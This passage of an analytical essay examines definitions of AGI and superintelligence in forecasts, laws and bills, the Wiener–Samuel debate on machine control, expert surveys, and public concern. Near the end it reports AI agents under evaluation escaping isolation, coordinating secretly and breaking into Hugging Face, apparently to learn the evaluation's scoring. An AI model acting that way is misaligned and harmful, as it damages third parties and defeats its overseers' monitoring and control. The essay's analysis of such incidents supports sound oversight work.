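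Part of the remaining difference comes from who was asked. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. It cites a 2022 survey of 33 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political events, who used the same definition as Metaculus. Their median estimate was a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2048. Changing the forecasters while keeping the definition fixed can apparently move the date by more than the full eighteen years. But the survey took place before the release of ChatGPT, which led many people to bring their forecasts forward, so timing explains some of the difference too.

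The Forecasting Research Institute offers a cleaner comparison because it put the same questions to several groups at the same time, so different definitions can't explain the gaps between their answers. The superforecasters' median forecast for AGI was 2047, only three years before the experts'. The groups differed more on when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success. The superforecasters' median was 2028, the experts' was 2030 and the general public's was 2037, nine years after the superforecasters'.

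Changes in forecasts over time have the same problem. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) notes that an aggregate forecast can move solely because different people are making it. Metaculus's date for weakly general AI moved ten months later between February 2025 and July 2026, while AI was progressing rapidly. New forecasters might have joined, or existing ones might have interpreted the rule about SAT exams differently. The post adds that individuals sometimes change their own definition of AGI between forecasts. This is a good reason to keep using a fixed question, even an odd one.

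Finding out how much of the eighteen-year gap is due to the definition would require asking the same people for forecasts under both definitions in the same month. Until then, "experts expect AGI in 2050" and "forecasters expect AGI in 2032" aren't really in conflict, and averaging them would produce a date that fits neither definition.

None of the three forecasts gives a date when AI will become dangerous, either. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity in September 2026, before any of these forecasts had come due. The institute's limit on cost makes sense for predicting when companies will replace employees, but a government planning a cyberattack might be willing to pay six times what human hackers would charge.

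### What laws count instead of intelligence

The European Union's AI Act defines an "AI system" broadly enough to include a spam filter. The definition covers any machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. It determines only which systems the Act can cover, and most of the stricter duties depend on what people use a system for, such as hiring or deciding who gets credit.

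The Act treats general-purpose models differently, since nobody can list all their uses in advance. A model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications. A computer doing a billion of these a second would take about 300 million years to do that many. A developer can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold.

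California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, including any used to fine-tune the model. It places its heaviest duties on developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing. Legislators later replaced this with a revenue test like California's, and the law takes effect in January 2027.

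California uses size only to decide which developers to regulate. Those developers must look out for a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines by the harm: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must have contributed in one of several ways, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Legislators wrote this definition without deciding whether the model is intelligent.

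One big advantage of counting operations over testing capability is that a developer knows the count before training starts. A model can't deliberately underperform on it, and outsiders can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran. But it measures the computing used in training, and the relationship between computing and danger keeps changing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5 times a year. If the most advanced models followed the same trend, a model just over California's line today would need a tenth as much computing to train in two and a half years. That would put it far below California's line and roughly level with the European one, and it would soon fall below that as well. The model would be just as dangerous, and many more people could afford to train it.

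Counting the operations used in training can also miss gains made afterward, such as the higher ARC-AGI-3 score that GPT-6 Astra got from a change of harness.

The hypothetical flaw-finding program would escape both sets of rules for a different reason. Europe's rules on systemic risk and California's rules on frontier models apply only to models with a broad range of uses, and the flaw-finder has one. This requirement is close to an idea of general intelligence, and it excludes a dangerous program that does only one thing. The rules could also cover a harmless model, if a developer used 10²⁶ operations on a failed training run that produced a barely capable chatbot. In Europe, the developer could at least argue that the model was harmless.

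Missing a model that the law should cover is usually a more serious error than including one it shouldn't, because the second error mostly creates paperwork. This is a reason to set a low threshold and let developers argue for exemptions, as the EU does. It also makes the power to revise the threshold more important than the number itself. The European Commission can change its own threshold, whereas in California a state department reviews the definitions every year and recommends changes to the legislature.

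### Banning a machine that nobody has built

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that people can do it safely and controllably. The definition is in the preamble rather than the call itself, and describes machines that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

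This definition is demanding and close to Good's ultraintelligent machine. A system that beat everyone at science, warfare and persuasion but wrote fiction no better than a good novelist might not qualify, depending on how people read "essentially all". That vagueness is fairly harmless in a petition and perhaps even useful, because two people who disagree about whether novels matter can both sign if neither wants anyone to build the machine they have in mind.

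The lack of a fixed definition becomes a problem once a petition turns into a law. Developers train one model after another and, as Pachocki admits, don't always know in advance which abilities will emerge. If a ban refers only to the finished superintelligence, an engineer can't tell from it whether next month's training run is legal.

Lawmakers can avoid defining intelligence by regulating something else. In March 2026 a draft bill from the Senate Legislative Counsel (2026) quoted the Statement's call for a prohibition, but proposed a moratorium on building AI data centres, which it defined by their buildings and equipment. *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data* explains that the moratorium would last until Congress passed an AI safety law. Inspectors can identify a data centre without a theory of intelligence, but the moratorium would also stop any harmless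 work that companies had planned to do there.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar tried to define superintelligence in their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and their definition changed within a month. An early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By the time they unveiled the bill on 23 September, the definition quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* required a system to exceed human performance "across most domains".

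Anyone who thinks that today's chatbots match people at translation, programming, school examinations and legal research could argue that the early wording already banned them. The later wording probably doesn't, unless "human" means an average human, which neither version specifies. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. Defendants would want to know whether their system had to beat an average person or the best one. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to give fair warning.

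Both versions also prohibit AI capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. This part describes exactly what people fear, and because it doesn't depend on intelligence, it would cover a narrow system that was dangerous enough. It is also almost impossible to test. AISI can build a copy of a company network and see whether a model takes it over, but no laboratory can run a comparable test for disempowering humanity.

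So the sponsors added a list of warning signs. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists others, including speeding up AI research, accessing secured systems without authorisation and continuing to run when someone tries to shut them down.

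This is the most workable part of the bill because testers can check for these abilities, but it is also the part most likely to cover existing systems. If Krakovna is right that deception comes with being good at modelling the world, every useful language model has some capacity to deceive. Claude already speeds up AI research. The list needs to set a level for each ability, as developers' capability thresholds do, or the ban on superintelligence would also ban most of today's leading models.

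Other proposals focus on how AI improves. Crowell & Moring report that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems, until federal safeguards are in place. Casar says his bill targets this too, and Common Dreams describes it as AI building more advanced versions of itself "without human input". Under that description, a company could avoid the ban by having one employee approve each step. If some human input is allowed, someone has to decide how much. Anthropic rates a quarter of its own research as led by Claude and none of it as done without people, so it isn't obvious where to set the limit.

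The FRONTIER Act, introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte in June 2026, leaves more to officials' judgement. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This would allow an official to act on a danger that no one had listed in advance. The official might also fail to act, or act for political reasons, and developers would have less warning of what was forbidden.

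None of these bills had become law by December 2026. The Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. President Donald Trump, who opposes such limits, can still veto any bill the new Congress passes.

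### "Super Intelligence" as a new name for AI

On 29 September 2026, six days after Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, Trump signed an executive order that gave the word a very different meaning. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) instructs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The order, reproduced in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines the new term as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, that covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. An agency's report would therefore call a program that recommends films Super Intelligence, though the program would fall far short of the Sanders–Casar bill's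 definition of superintelligence.

Trump's stated reason was that the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) says the order changes no statute and places no obligations on private companies. But the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new legal definition reflecting AI's growing capabilities, and doesn't say whether the proposal has to be public. If Congress adopted a broader or narrower definition, every law that relies on the present one could start to cover different products. In late November Trump said the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term mandatory, though The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports that a binding rule could face a free-speech challenge.

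The new name has spread to diplomacy. When the United States and China agreed in September to hold talks, Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Officials can meet under two names, but they would need to be more careful about terms if they negotiated a ban. The American government currently uses "super intelligence" so broadly that a treaty banning it in that sense would also ban spam filters.

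The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on the same day as the order, shows that an agreement's name can matter little to what it covers. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement between Trump and six AI companies, which Arnold & Porter list as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The accord's commitments concern ordinary frontier models, the most advanced ones that companies are training and deploying now. Each company agrees to monitor its models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and to make sure that they don't break into computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team and then an outside auditor check that these controls work, and a board committee oversees the arrangement.

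The companies can carry out those commitments without knowing what superintelligence is. The accord's weaknesses are in testing. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, and leaves the companies to develop standards together. Two companies could therefore both keep their promises but use different criteria for a passing result.

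### Whether any workable definition will do

One could conclude from this that the choice of definition isn't very important as long as people can apply it. Drink-driving laws support this view. No theory of drunkenness identifies the exact blood alcohol concentration at which a driver becomes dangerous, and countries set different limits, but the laws work well because police can measure alcohol and drivers know the limit in advance. Turing and Chollet defended their definitions similarly, as useful replacements for a question that nobody could settle.

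A stipulated definition has to be related to its purpose as well as easy to apply, and people can disagree about the purpose. The alcohol limit for drivers works because alcohol makes people drive worse. A ban on drivers over six feet tall would be even easier to enforce, but height has no such connection to safety.

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) sort definitions of AGI into types and argue that these rest on incompatible values, with social, political and ethical assumptions behind them. Tech Policy Press' *What Do We Mean When We Say "Artificial General Intelligence?"* discusses their paper under the heading "thick concepts", the philosophers' name for concepts that both describe and evaluate. "Cruel", for example, describes how someone behaves and also condemns it. Calling a machine generally intelligent likewise involves a judgment about which abilities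 are worth having.

The clearest example is a leaked agreement, described in Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI*, in which OpenAI and Microsoft measured AGI by whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. Accountants could apply this test, and it may have suited a contract about money. But a system that was only very good at selling advertisements might pass, even though one that cured malaria and gave the treatment away would fail. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition also uses an economic measure, though a less extreme one. It counts economically useful tasks in mainly non-physical occupations, so a machine could be AGI without being able to do any of the work of a plumber or a nurse who lifts patients.

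In *Position*, a later paper, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues accept that contested ideas are a problem only when people ignore the disagreement. They want researchers to stop treating AGI as the field's guiding goal. The traps they describe include "Illusion of Consensus" and "Presuming Value-Neutrality". A newspaper creates the first when it compares forecasts of 2032 and 2050 as if they were about the same machine. Their first recommendation is to be more specific about goals. That is hardly an argument against stipulating definitions, and someone who believes that any workable definition will do could accept most of it.

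People still disagree about whether technical experts can make the choice for everyone. They probably can for a forecast, because a reader who dislikes the criteria can ignore the date or write a different question. People can't ignore a law in the same way. Raising a threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations requires no claim about intelligence, but it frees some developers from safety duties and leaves the public with more of the risk that their models turn out to be dangerous. Engineers can estimate the size of that risk, but they have no special authority to decide who should bear it.

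## Whether control matters more than intelligence

The danger from a machine might depend more on whether people can control it than on how capable it is. Control here means people's ability to direct, correct, limit or stop a system, which depends on both the system and the institutions around it. People live safely with many machines that outperform them, such as calculators, and sometimes fail to stop much simpler ones. A ban on superintelligence instead treats a machine's ability as the source of the danger. Two computing pioneers argued about this in the journal *Science* in 1960.

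### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people haven't put in. He thought this belief led people to assume they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

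Wiener's main example was a program that played checkers. It used the record of its earlier games to adjust how much weight it gave to factors such as captured pieces and mobility. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that the programmer no longer had "completely effective control" over it. This was a limited loss of control, since the programmer could still unplug it.

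Wiener's argument about speed is stronger. A machine no more intelligent than people may still work so much faster that they don't understand what it did until long after it has finished. He compares this to a car that hits a wall before the driver can react. The car needs no intelligence for this to happen. At 30 metres a second, a driver who takes a second and a half to react will travel 45 metres before touching the brake.

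An operator also has to know when to stop the machine. Wiener compares an operator without that information to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but don't tell him what position he is in, so he falls over. In another example, the owner of a bottle factory sets it to maximum productivity. He could halt production at any time, but he finds out six months too late that nobody is buying the bottles, and he goes bankrupt.

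Put as a formula, Wiener's point is that people can prevent the damage only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

Control requires people to notice a problem, understand it and act before the damage is irreversible. In August 2012, faulty trading software at the American firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes while staff tried to work out what was wrong. Few people would call that software intelligent. A more intelligent machine might do things that take people longer to understand, but people can respond too late even when the machine isn't intelligent.

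Wiener wrote that if people can't intervene in a machine's operation in time, they had better be sure the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He worried about machines that would learn to fight a nuclear war. Engineers couldn't train one on real nuclear wars, so they would have to use a war game. If the rules for winning didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules and destroy the country.

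Wiener had another argument that does depend on intelligence. Slaveholders want their slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, he wrote, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He thought that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters, and that machines would come closer to dominating people as they became more capable. But a slave has interests of his own and a machine might not, which weakens the comparison.

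Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a checkers program of the kind Wiener described, published a refutation that September. In the passage reproduced in *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* (Today in Science History), he insists that a machine has no will and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argues that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or are derived from them by following the programmer's rules. Samuel wrote that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

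This is a good reply to the comparison with slaves, but it doesn't affect the argument about speed and purpose. The bottle factory has no will of its own, yet it ruins its owner by doing exactly what he asked. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" could also include the dangerous intermediate goals that defenders of instrumental convergence expect. In 1960 Samuel could say that a programmer had specified the rules, but today's developers specify a training process and then test the resulting model to find out what it does.

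Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described AI as "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and he hadn't changed his mind nearly two decades later. In draft comments on one of Wiener's papers from the early 1950s, Samuel (1981) thought Wiener had underestimated computers, and he expected them to take over many of the tasks that Wiener had considered beyond them. But he also called Wiener's later warnings "an almost paranoid obsession" and his fears largely unjustified. Wiener had written in 1960 that the brain was a far more efficient control apparatus than any machine in "the higher areas of logic". So Samuel worried less than Wiener did, even though he had a higher opinion of machine intelligence.

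Samuel's judgement in 1981 relied partly on the absence of any disaster. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, by the history project Pessimists Archive, similarly notes that Wiener's prophecies didn't come true. That is evidence against Wiener's more sweeping predictions, such as mass unemployment. His warning in *Science* applies when people give a fast machine the wrong purpose and can't undo what it does. The lack of disaster is weaker evidence against that warning, because people gave few important jobs to such machines in the decades that followed.

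Samuel did agree with one of Wiener's earlier remarks, that the dangers of the machine are only those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". This puts the blame on people, who can still be harmed by their own mistakes, as the bankrupt owner of the bottle factory was. It doesn't help us estimate how likely the harm is.

### Power instead of intelligence

The best-known recent case for a conclusion like Samuel's is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change the world as electricity did, over decades, with people and institutions controlling the pace.

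Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can place mice, people and future machines on a single scale of intelligence. They think the right thing to look at is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. People became powerful by developing technology, without any change in their biology, and Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a continuation of that technology. A machine that outperforms a person working alone might not outperform a person using AI.

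The flaw-finding program is capable of finding a way into a hospital's network, but it has no power over the hospital until somebody uses its list of flaws or connects it to the network. Someone assessing the risk needs to know both what the program can do and what people have connected it to.

But even if abilities can't be reduced to one number, a system that is better than another at everything can be ranked above it, because it comes out ahead however anyone weights the abilities. It may be impossible to say whether a chess champion is more intelligent than a novelist, but a person outperforms a mouse on most cognitive tasks, and Good's ultraintelligent machine would outperform people in the same way. People can understand that description and worry about such a machine without a single scale of intelligence.

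Power is also hard to separate from intelligence, since people used their intelligence to invent the technology that made them powerful. The most powerful people aren't usually the cleverest, but they can hire clever people. A government that wants a new weapon employs physicists, and it could use AI for some of the same work.

Measuring AI against a person who uses AI creates another problem, because each improvement in AI then counts as an improvement in people. For some years, a strong chess player working with a computer could beat a computer playing alone. Today, a human partner adds little or nothing to the best programs. The pair still plays superb chess, but that doesn't mean the human is in charge.

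Narayanan and Kapoor consider chess unusual because fast calculation helps so much in games that AI can far surpass people. In most real tasks, they think, unpredictability limits how well anyone can do, and people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

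The evidence on this is mixed. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, raised accuracy from about 40 per cent to about 90 on a task that isn't mainly about speed. The Forecasting Research Institute has found that language models already forecast better than the median member of the public. Superforecasters were still ahead at the time, but the institute extrapolated that the models would catch up by mid-2027. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) found that the model won most debates against people when it had personal details about the person it was trying to persuade. That is impressive, but changing someone's mind in a debate is different from getting them to act against their own interests.

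Narayanan and Kapoor's view of control is closer to Wiener's concerns than to Samuel's. They don't expect developers to make AI safe just by training it to behave well. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish someone advertising a product from someone trying to steal passwords, so the defence has to include measures such as email filters. They recommend controlling AI systems with methods that engineers already use on other software, including monitoring, automatic shut-offs and giving each program only the access it needs.

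They also expect businesses to be careful. A company wouldn't let AI make consequential decisions until it had proved reliable in less important ones, and a badly controlled system would make too many mistakes to be worth using. There is some truth in this, but a good record provides limited reassurance about rare failures. If a system makes 1,000 decisions without a serious error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), which would mean about 3,000 serious errors in a million decisions. A company racing its competitors might accept that risk, especially if others would bear most of the damage.

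Slow institutions can both help and hinder the control of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that hospitals, courts and government departments will take years to adopt AI fully, which gives people time to find problems. But the same institutions may also take years to respond to a problem once AI is in use. Wiener pointed out that difficulties arise whenever two things that control each other work at very different speeds, whichever is faster.

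In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans go further than Narayanan and Kapoor. They argue that it is a basic mistake to discuss large models as if they were intelligent agents. They see such a model as a way for people to use information that other people have accumulated, more like writing, markets and bureaucracies than like a mind. If they are right, people should ask similar questions about AI as about those institutions, such as who benefits and who can object.

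The comparison between AI and markets may be correct, but that wouldn't make it reassuring, because people can lose control of something that isn't an agent. A market has no desires, and nobody would try to measure its intelligence, yet governments have often failed to stop a financial crash.

### Tools that can't be controlled and agents that can

Researchers who work on AI are divided along similar lines. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 of them to find out why their estimates of P(doom), the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, differ so much. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, and about 10 per cent replied. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

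Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Four of them bear directly on control and goals:

| Statement | Share who agree | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
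| Future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Field found that the answers formed two clusters. In the first, which Field calls the "controllable tool" view, people who thought AI would remain a tool also tended to think that its risks were overstated and that people could always turn it off. In the second, the "uncontrollable agent" view, people expected AI to have drives for self-preservation and thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

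These are clusters of beliefs, not two camps that every expert belongs to. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was statistically significant and at least 0.25. At that minimum, one answer accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the other, so many experts could hold a mixture of views.

The cluster names also combine two questions, whether a system has a will of its own and whether people can control it. A guide dog is an agent with its own desires, but it reliably does what its owner needs. Knight Capital's trading software was a tool, but it was out of control for 45 minutes. Someone could therefore agree with Samuel that machines have no will and still doubt that people can always stop them.

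Judging by the averages, many experts seem to separate the question of whether people can control AI from the question of what kind of thing it will become. Safety researchers and academics differ by only about a third of a point on whether drives for self-preservation will emerge. They differ by more than one and a half points on whether people can always turn AI off, almost as much as on whether the risks are overstated. The main disagreement between these groups seems to be about control.

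But that is a lot to conclude from very few safety researchers. Their averages are all consistent with a group of seven, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship in Cambridge that Field also attended. The wording also matters, because an expert who thinks people can nearly always turn AI off should still reject the first statement, which says "always". The second is about "sufficiently advanced" AI, so two people could agree with it while imagining very different machines.

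Field suggests that some experts dismiss the risk because they don't know the research on it. Among people who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent thought that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But people who are already worried are more likely to read about scalable oversight. Field also had participants read a short passage, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and their answers barely changed. People can't learn much from a few minutes' reading, but the result doesn't support the idea that unfamiliarity is the cause.

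Two of Field's figures differ between the abstract and the detailed results. Field writes in the abstract that only 21 per cent of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. In the detailed results, 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had either never heard of it or only heard of it, so at least 37 per cent had heard of it. The share who agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks differs only trivially, at 78 per cent in the abstract and 77 per cent in the results.

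Field doesn't give the dates of the survey, but one of the passages came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, so the experts answered between then and the paper's release in 2025. Experts might answer the question about turning AI off differently after the events of 2026. The low response rate is another reason not to treat the percentages as the opinion of experts as a whole, and Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

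### What the arguments turn on

A survey shows which beliefs go together, but not where two people's reasoning first diverges. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) looked for that point in what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast, an American interview programme. They have since extended the study to episodes from April 2018 to March 2026.

Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately broke each guest's argument into premises of five types: facts about the present, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions, and judgements about what is good or bad. A third model, GPT-4.1, combined their answers. The models also filled in premises that a guest hadn't stated but that the argument needed to make sense.

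Truong and colleagues then paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one on the same topic, leaving out pairs by the same person. On existential risk this produced 9,182 pairs, 7,526 of which were real disagreements. For each disagreement, they used the models to check whether it would disappear if the two people settled some other disagreement first. If it wouldn't, they counted it as a root.

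Claims about causes made up 40 per cent of the roots on existential risk, and forecasts made up 26 per cent. Both types made up a larger share of the roots than of all the premises guests used. Facts about the present made up only 19 per cent of the roots, but 39 per cent of all premises. Value judgements made up 11 per cent of the roots, which leaves about 4 per cent for definitions.

One example is the disagreement between the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks the risks are manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can guarantee control of a superintelligence. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could help people recover from a catastrophic failure, and whether the history of countermeasures is relevant when there might be no second chance. These questions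 are all about control, and neither man needs a definition of intelligence to answer them.

The guests' causal arguments resemble those in the 1960 dispute between Wiener and Samuel. Twelve of the pessimists argued that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would escape control, and others argued that technology would outpace human oversight. Some of the optimists replied that engineers design AI, so it has none of the drives that evolution gave to animals. Truong and colleagues summarise this as a dispute between emergence and design.

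The figure of 4 per cent is probably too low, so it is weak support for leaving intelligence undefined. In the first version of the study, Truong and colleagues noted that forecasts about existential risk almost always depend on unstated premises about causes and definitions. If one guest expects superintelligence in ten years and another in fifty, the models may record a disagreement about a forecast when the guests have different machines in mind. The AGI dates discussed earlier show how easily that can happen.

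The language models may also be biased. Truong and colleagues mention earlier research by Koçak in which such models diagnosed the sources of conflicts nearly as well as people did, but attributed too many of them to beliefs about causes. In the new study, causes came out higher than expected in every debate. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they were checking the extraction, not how the models classified the disagreements.

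In the debate about AI companions, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, argued on the podcast that conversations with AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman found AI's growing role in relationships concerning because he thinks real human contact is better. More data on loneliness wouldn't settle this disagreement, because Huberman questions whether comfort from a machine is the kind of good people should want, not whether the app may help. Truong and colleagues conclude that the debate depends on what human connection is and whether an artificial version can count.

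Their evidence for this is weak. Causes were still the largest source of root disagreements about companionship, at 42 per cent. Definitions and values came up somewhat more often than expected, but neither difference was statistically significant, and the debate contained only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions. About three-quarters of the pairs didn't contradict each other, which suggests many guests were discussing different things.

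Disagreements about causes and forecasts have the advantage that events can provide evidence about them. Some evidence about control emerged in July 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were likely responsible and moved to contain them.

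In August, METR published an independent investigation which found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

Wiener's condition was not met. The attack was over in three days, but OpenAI didn't work out whose agents were behind it until nine days after it began. Like the owner of the bottle factory, OpenAI had the means to stop the agents but didn't know it needed to.

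People had to make several different judgements about the incident, and most of them didn't involve intelligence:

| Judgement | What people needed to know |
|---|---|
| Whether the agents could break into a real company | That they had done it |
| How they got out of the evaluation | What access they had, and where the isolation failed |
| Why nobody stopped them sooner | Who was monitoring them, and what the monitors could see |
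| Why they attacked | What goal they had been given, and what their messages and reasoning showed |
| Whether it could happen again | How good the next agents will be at getting past the new safeguards |

Narayanan and Kapoor could describe the break-in as a failure of ordinary engineering, since their list of ways to control AI includes isolation, monitoring and limited access. Someone with the "agent" view could point out that nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and that they did so to pursue an aim of their own. Samuel might have called that aim a subsidiary intention, derived from the task of doing well in the evaluation. These descriptions are compatible, and all rely on the same facts about goals, access and supervision.

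The incident is harder to reconcile with the idea that companies will keep badly controlled AI away from anything important because using it there would be bad for business. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, but only after the agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The agents also got this access themselves, without anyone deciding to trust them with it.

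Motives are harder to assess than access. METR had to infer the agents' goals from what they wrote and did, and a model's written reasoning may not reveal everything that influences its behaviour. Investigators have to decide how much to trust that evidence, but their judgement doesn't depend on whether the agents were intelligent by Chollet's definition or by Legg and Hutter's.

Only the last judgement comes close to requiring a view on intelligence. OpenAI can close the routes these agents used, and testers can check that they are closed. But they can't list every route a better agent might find. To estimate the risk from unknown routes, they need some idea of how well future agents will solve problems that nobody has prepared them for, which is roughly what Chollet wants to measure. They could instead call this a capability for escaping restricted environments and test it in many different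 ones.

It is hard to say whether control or intelligence matters more, because the outcome depends on both. The agents would never have reached Hugging Face if their isolation had been sound, but much weaker agents would probably have failed to reach it even with the same faulty isolation. A developer can't call a system controlled without saying what the system is able to do, because controls that contain one system may not contain a more capable one. The developer also has to check the controls again whenever the system's abilities change.

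## What the public worries about

People outside the AI companies can't check whether the controls work, and they hear experts disagree about what AI is and what it will become. This uncertainty could explain public concern, the worry about AI that people report in surveys. People may be uneasy because they don't know what kind of intelligence companies are building or whether anyone can control it.

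If uncertainty about control explains public concern about AI, people should worry mostly about machines that escape control or have minds of their own, and much less about harm from obedient machines. People who know more about AI should be calmer, and concern should rise after events that make control look less secure. But if people worry just as much about losing their jobs to an obedient machine, or if concern stays level after machines escape, uncertainty about control can't be the whole explanation.

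The most direct test would be to ask worried people whether they would stop worrying if they knew AI would always obey. Pollsters usually ask simpler questions, so most of the evidence comes from comparing answers across worries, groups and dates.

### How concerned people are

Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, asked 3,488 US adults between 22 and 28 June how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. Just over half were more concerned than excited. Earlier results from Pew Research Center show when that concern developed:

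| Date | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned | Equally concerned and excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% | 45% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% | 46% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 10% | 36% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% | 38% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% | 37% |

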